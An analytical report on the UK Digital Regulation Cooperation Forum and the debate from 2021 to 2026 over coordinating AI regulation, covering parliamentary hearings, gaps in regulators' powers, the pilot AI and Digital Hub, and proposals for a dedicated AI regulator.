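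Jones described the Forum as connective tissue between the regulators. On a recent visit to Brussels, where no equivalent body existed, she had found people frustrated that nobody was joining up the EU's new digital laws. But she did not want the Forum to become "a sort of AI super-regulator", and stressed that it was not specifically an AI body. She also thought some of the white paper's central functions, such as judging how well the whole system worked, clearly belonged to the government.

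Greg Clark, the committee's chair, found it "rather eccentric" that the country's main meeting place for regulators was "a kind of private members club". He asked why the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency was not a member, given the importance of AI in healthcare. Jones replied that no other regulator had applied, that a new member would need enough in common with all four existing members, and that the benefits would have to justify the extra coordination. Edwards added that regulators could still work together in pairs, and that a permanent body of 30 would be unwieldy.

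These are sensible reasons for keeping the Forum small. They also support Clark's complaint, because the government relied on dozens of regulators to apply the same principles and needed some way to coordinate those outside the Forum.

The members were better at describing the benefits of working together. Dame Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, said that Ofcom was learning from more experienced regulators how to audit algorithms, and that joint horizon scanning was quicker than four separate efforts. The Forum had a central team of about 18 people at the time. Ofcom had about 50 specialists in data science and machine learning among 1,350 staff, and the FCA had 75 people in advanced analytics. Dawes thought Ofcom had enough resources for its existing remit, but said it would need more money if the government asked it to do more on AI.

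### Four regulators report few gaps

The committee also asked the members whether they had looked for gaps in their own powers. Jessica Rusu of the FCA was content with the FCA's powers. Edwards had not specifically analysed the ICO's powers against the white paper, but had found no gaps in them. Will Hayter of the CMA mentioned one gap. A bill then before Parliament would let the CMA investigate algorithms in its digital markets work but not in its other competition and consumer work. Clark complained of "a kind of sluggishness", since the bill was a chance to ask for any powers the CMA lacked.

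Dawes confirmed one gap when MPs raised a fake audio clip of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, which had recently spread on social media. She said nobody in the country could order platforms to remove it. Ofcom could act against a broadcaster, and the Online Safety Act would let it hold the largest platforms to their own policies on disinformation, but Parliament had decided not to make those policies compulsory.

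A harm can fall outside every regulator's remit, as the fake clip did, even when each regulator is fully equipped for its own. Asking each regulator about its own powers will not reliably find such cases. Edwards himself called a gap analysis of the whole economy "a really important task", and Dawes wanted the government to look for gaps across the regulatory system.

### The £10 million and the gap analysis

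The committee's interim report also asked for a narrow AI bill in the King's Speech of November 2023. The government replied that month that it did not want to rush to legislate, but in February 2024 it promised to review gaps in regulators' powers and remits. It also announced a steering committee of officials and key regulators, and £10 million to build up regulators' AI expertise. Clark welcomed the planned review in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step*.

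The final report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, came out on 28 May 2024, shortly before a general election. The committee accepted the sectoral approach with reservations. It said the UK was "entitled to pursue its own, distinct approach", but the next government should be ready to legislate if existing powers and AI developers' voluntary commitments proved insufficient. It also wanted quarterly reviews of how well the approach was working.

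The committee called the £10 million "clearly insufficient". Divided equally among the 14 regulators that ministers had asked to publish AI plans, it would have given each about £714,000, or roughly 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover. Microsoft's turnover is a poor guide to what regulation costs. The Ada Lovelace Institute had made a more useful comparison, noting that regulation in fields such as civil aviation and medicines costs tens of millions of pounds a year or more. The regulators also had other income. The FCA gets all its funding from fees paid by the firms it regulates. Ofcom charges fees too, but the Treasury caps its spending. The committee suggested that a levy on industry could pay for more of the work on AI.

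The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wanted the new steering committee to guide regulators whose remits overlapped and, "where necessary", direct them, while respecting their independence. Ministers had rejected a similar power for the Digital Regulation Board two years earlier. The MPs did not explain how a committee that included government officials could direct regulators without compromising their independence. They also wanted the gap analysis to suggest ways for regulators to run joint investigations, refer cases to each other and share more information. By then it was too late to change any regulator's powers before the election, so they asked the next government to complete the analysis and publish it as soon as possible.

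The new Labour government replied in January 2025. It agreed that the UK needed AI-specific legislation and promised to consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). It also said it would help regulators develop guidance for their sectors, partly through a new Regulatory Innovation Office. The binding rules could reduce some risks at their source but would not create a regulator for recruitment.

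The government had not published the gap analysis before the committee's final report, and it is unclear whether it has done so since. In October 2025 Birtwistle said that people in government, the regulators and the Alan Turing Institute had done considerable work on the powers and money regulators needed. He did not mention a published analysis, and said that ministers had announced no plans to deal with the gaps in regulators' capability and resources.

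## Results and new verdicts, 2025 and 2026

Early in 2024 the Forum surveyed staff at its four member regulators, asking what difference they thought the Forum had made and what feedback they had heard from outside contacts. The DRCF's *Delivering impact through cooperation* (2024) summarised the results that July. It refers to "many in-depth responses" but does not give the number of people surveyed or how many replied.

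The staff thought that joint research saved money. The FCA had shared the cost of two studies, one with the CMA on how consumers use generative AI and one with the ICO on attitudes to digital assets. The Forum described the savings as significant but gave no figures. Staff also said that the Forum helped them reach a wider range of companies, charities and foreign regulators than they could separately. They were well placed to judge whether joint projects avoided duplicate work, but they were assessing their own employers' scheme and could not say whether consumers were better off.

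The DRCF also cited outside evidence. Respondents to a call for input had welcomed a clear joint paper by the CMA and the ICO on website designs that steer people into poor choices. Between 2020 and 2023, more than 160 publications by government, Parliament, companies, academics and charities referred to the Forum. This suggests that the Forum was becoming better known, but the total does not measure what people thought of it, and presumably includes the critical Lords report of 2021.

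### The AI and Digital Hub

The Forum's AI and Digital Hub provides better evidence, because it had a target and a published budget. The government-funded pilot ran for a year from April 2024. It gave businesses free advice on new products that fell under at least two member regulators, according to the DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025).

For example, a start-up might want to use AI to analyse people's spending and suggest loans, which would raise questions under both the FCA's rules and data protection law. The start-up would describe the product, explain why it was new and how it would benefit the public, and set out its regulatory questions. Specialists from the regulators would help it refine the questions. One regulator would then lead the drafting of a joint answer, which both would have to approve. The advice was informal and non-binding,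 so the start-up could not treat it as a guarantee against enforcement. The Hub also published anonymised case studies for other businesses.

The Hub received 30 applications, mostly from small businesses with questions about AI. It gave nine applicants a full response and another 11 partial help. The other 10 did not meet the criteria, stopped engaging or could not proceed for other reasons. The Hub aimed to respond within eight weeks, but accepted applications took between 93 and 169 days, or about 13 to 24 weeks. The Forum nevertheless concluded in its report that the advice was "timely".

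Some of the delay came from applicants, who often needed help to work out what to ask. The regulators also contributed, because they were still developing policy on some subjects and had different procedures for approving advice. They also differed in how much risk they would accept, which made it hard to agree a text. The DRCF admitted that "fully cohesive responses" were still an ambition.

That admission matters for the argument about voluntary cooperation because the regulators found it hard to give a single answer even though they had chosen the cases and their advice was not binding. A body with power to direct them might have settled the wording sooner. But the Forum did not publish how much of the delay came from disagreement, so it is unclear how much time such a power would have saved.

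The Hub cost £1.27 million, including £256,000 to set it up, or about £63,000 for each of the 20 businesses it helped. This overstates the cost of the advice, because the total also covers marketing, videos and an evaluation. Staffing during the pilot year cost about £40,000 per business. A permanent service could probably cost less per business, since its procedures would already exist, but it would also need more applicants. A marketing campaign appeared 3.1 million times on LinkedIn and noticeably increased applications, but the Hub still received only 30 that year.

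The Forum commissioned a consultancy, the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services, to evaluate the Hub. The consultants interviewed people involved and reviewed documents. Businesses told them the Hub's advice had saved time and money and helped them understand the rules. One said it would otherwise have launched in the UK without knowing which requirements applied. Another made the UK a priority market after getting advice. The consultants recommended continuing the Hub on a modestly larger scale, with more flexible deadlines and additional services such as "regulatory sprints".

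These comments are good evidence that some businesses found the Hub useful. But the published results do not compare those businesses with similar ones that asked each regulator separately, so they cannot show that joint advice was worth the extra time. They also do not show whether the products became safer or fairer for customers. The regulators said the pilot had improved their own working relationships, which may prove as valuable as the advice, but the Forum published no measure of that improvement.

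### A proposal to override regulators

The Hub helped businesses comply with existing rules. The AI Opportunities Action Plan considered a more radical approach. The technology investor Matt Clifford wrote it for the government, and ministers published it in January 2025. It warned that individual regulators might lack the incentives to promote innovation on the scale the government wanted. If so, it said, ministers might need to create a central body with the power to override regulators.

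The Lords committee had also wanted a body that could overrule regulators, but its Digital Regulation Board would have settled conflicts between them. The Action Plan's central body would have helped companies try out AI products that a cautious regulator might hold back. In the case of the loan start-up, the Board might have told the FCA and the ICO to agree on their requirements, while the central body might have allowed a trial without some of those requirements. Such a trial would resolve the regulators' different attitudes to risk by favouring the more permissive one, which would be a poor way to settle a disagreement about consumer protection.

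The government has explored a related idea, the AI Growth Lab, in which companies could test AI products with some regulations relaxed. In February 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said officials had consulted on the Lab but had not finished designing it, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He wanted to protect human rights, workers' rights and intellectual property from any relaxation.

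### Three regulators before the Joint Committee

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, began an inquiry in July 2025 into whether existing law protected people's rights from AI. It heard the Ada Lovelace Institute's criticisms before questioning Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC on 4 February 2026. The transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), shows how unequal the three regulators' resources were.

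Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said the regulator had about 100 technology experts and 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, and had the resources to keep up. William Malcolm of the ICO said he could "always use more" but thought his office could manage by setting priorities. Dr Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, said its budget had been stuck at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to carry out its legal functions. She described this as a 35% cut over ten years. In its response to the Action Plan, the government had promised to discuss regulators' future needs with them before the spending review, but it had not done so with the EHRC.

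The EHRC is not a member of the Forum, so its position supports the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that regulators outside the Forum needed central help more than its members did. Breeze said the Forum was willing to admit more regulators if it found a gap, but four was "about right" because a larger group would be harder to coordinate. Ofcom had said much the same in 2021.

Alex Sobel, who later became the committee's chair, asked how far the Forum had achieved its objectives. Breeze replied that it had replaced its six original objectives with five priorities, which it pursued by sharing knowledge, advising businesses and bringing people together. Malcolm praised the Forum's new Thematic Innovation Hub and a recent call for evidence on agentic AI (systems that can carry out tasks with little supervision). Neither gave a measure of success or an example of a harm the Forum had prevented.

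Malcolm added that regulators worked in pairs when they needed to. Ofcom and the ICO were cooperating directly on age checks and on Grok, the AI chatbot on the social network X. Ofcom was investigating X over Grok, including whether X had taken proper account of people's privacy, a subject close to the ICO's remit. This is encouraging evidence that the two regulators could cooperate on a live case. It is weaker evidence of the Forum's value, because they might have cooperated without it, although relationships built there may have helped.

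The hearing also exposed a gap in the regulators' remits. When Lord Alton of Liverpool, who chaired it, asked whether anything fell outside all of them, Breeze said that "nothing immediately springs to mind", although he said some AI chatbots and image generators were on the edge of Ofcom's remit. The MP Peter Swallow later asked about misleading AI-generated content. Breeze said that Ofcom had no power over disinformation that was legal and not harmful to children, and that he knew of no other UK body that had such power. MPs had found the same gap in 2023, when they asked Ofcom about the fake recording of Keir Starmer.

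### Whether AI needs its own regulator

Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines, which can do great good or great damage and have a dedicated regulator. Breeze thought the answer depended on whether AI was more like pharmaceuticals or more like electricity, a general-purpose technology that governments mostly regulate through its uses. He would want any coordinating body to delegate to Ofcom the matters that Ofcom understood best.

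Stephenson said the government should first give existing regulators enough money to work together. Some areas, such as social security, might then need more regulation. She cited a scheme by HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, to find people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of cases, the claimants had not left permanently. Cooperation between the Forum's members would not have solved the underlying problem of unreliable travel data, although the ICO might have investigated how HMRC used the data.

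Computer Weekly overstated what the regulators told the committee when it reported that they favoured a coordinating body over a single "super-regulator". Only Breeze discussed a coordinating body, and he did so conditionally. Stephenson wanted support for existing regulators, while Malcolm did not choose between the options. The regulators argued more for keeping sector expertise than for any particular way of coordinating it.

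The regulators lack some powers over AI that better coordination would not give them. Stephenson and Malcolm confirmed that their organisations could not refuse approval for a new AI product. Companies must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but Malcolm said the ICO had "no veto as such". Breeze said that Ofcom had no powers over the developers of the underlying models.

### The minister defends the sectoral approach

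Narayan defended the sectoral approach before the committee on 25 February and said he preferred to look for gaps by starting with particular harms. He cited the government's discovery that the Online Safety Act might not cover some AI chatbots. Ministers had sought powers in the Crime and Policing Bill to bring those chatbots under the Act.

Two years after the previous government promised to review gaps in AI regulation, as MPs had requested in 2023, Dame Chi Onwurah asked whether the government had completed the analysis. Narayan, the minister in charge of AI policy, said he had not seen "a single look" at the gaps across AI as a whole. He could not say whether regulators outside his department's responsibility had done their own checks for gaps.

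Narayan's approach can work well when a harm is visible. Ministers are less likely to hear when a CV-screening tool unfairly rejects a job applicant, because she may not know that the employer used one. Narayan also relied on regular reviews of each sector's rules, but these might miss the problem because recruitment has no regulator of its own.

Narayan offered regulators practical help instead of a new structure. The government had announced a fund to improve regulators' AI skills, and its AI Security Institute tested advanced models before release in cooperation with developers. He gave the Institute's contacts with Ofcom as an example of coordination. He did not mention the Forum, which suggests it had little place in his account of how the government dealt with AI risks.

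### The proposed AI regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights disagreed with Narayan. Its report of 14 September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators responsible for some AI harms. It said that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". The Forum brings together only four of those regulators and is not specifically an AI body, so its existence does not refute this.

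The committee's main concern, beyond coordination, was that existing laws apply mostly when someone puts an AI system to use, so responsibility often falls on a business or public authority that bought the system and cannot see how it works. The committee wanted an AI Bill that would make developers responsible too, with stricter rules for riskier systems. The Bill would ban some uses and require advance approval for others. The ban would also cover very powerful systems that might escape human control, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

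A single, independent AI regulator would have a basis in law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) gives it these main functions:

- It would be the central contact for anyone with concerns about the use of AI.
- It would monitor harms and risks across the economy.
- It would issue codes of practice and set transparency requirements.
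- It would penalise AI providers that broke the rules.

Rijo adds that it would be able to take systems off the market.

These proposals would help the rejected job applicant considerably. The retailer would have to tell her it was using AI if the tool could significantly affect her, and she would know where to complain. The tool's developer would have to look for risks such as discrimination against people with career gaps. If the new law classed recruitment tools as high-risk, the developer might also need approval before selling the tool. At present, neither the ICO nor the EHRC can require the tool to be checked before it goes on the market.

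Unlike the Digital Regulation Board, the new regulator would supervise companies itself. In announcing its proposals, the committee did not explain how the new body would share work with the existing ones. If the retailer's tool misused personal data, both the AI regulator and the ICO might investigate. A single AI regulator could increase the need for coordination unless Parliament decided which body should lead or gave the new regulator the power to delegate that Breeze suggested. The existing duties to consult would not settle which body leads, because they leave the final decision with each regulator.

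Earlier that month, the campaign organisation Open Rights Group had also called for a dedicated regulator, an independent watchdog that could block AI deployments and require audits, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026).

### The position in late 2026

The government had two months to respond to the Joint Committee. Privacy International says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed "with no commitments", which could mean that ministers replied without promising anything or that they did not reply. The campaign group joined other organisations in writing to the Prime Minister and Narayan to complain about the government's failure to regulate AI.

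In the King's Speech of July 2024, ministers promised legislation for developers of the most powerful AI models, but Rijo noted in October 2026 that no AI Bill had appeared. A new Prime Minister did give AI more political weight in July 2026 by promoting Narayan and allowing him to attend Cabinet. The Joint Committee on Human Rights welcomed this as an opportunity, since Narayan had given it evidence and was still in charge of AI.

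Pressure for legislation has continued. On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including the lack of a statutory right for the government to access new models, a power to stop their release and a compulsory system for reporting incidents. The committee was mainly concerned with the most advanced models, where the AI Security Institute depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. It wanted ministers to explain how existing and new laws would work together. The Forum could advise on that, but its members could not create the missing powers by agreement.

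The Forum was still a voluntary group of four in March 2026, according to Mondaq, and its website presents this status as an advantage. Neither Breeze nor Malcolm asked the Joint Committee for a statutory footing, and Malcolm said the Forum was "driving effective collaboration". At an event the Forum held in Parliament, the FCA favoured using established rules for AI and Ofcom said it would use existing powers where necessary, according to the Forum's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*.
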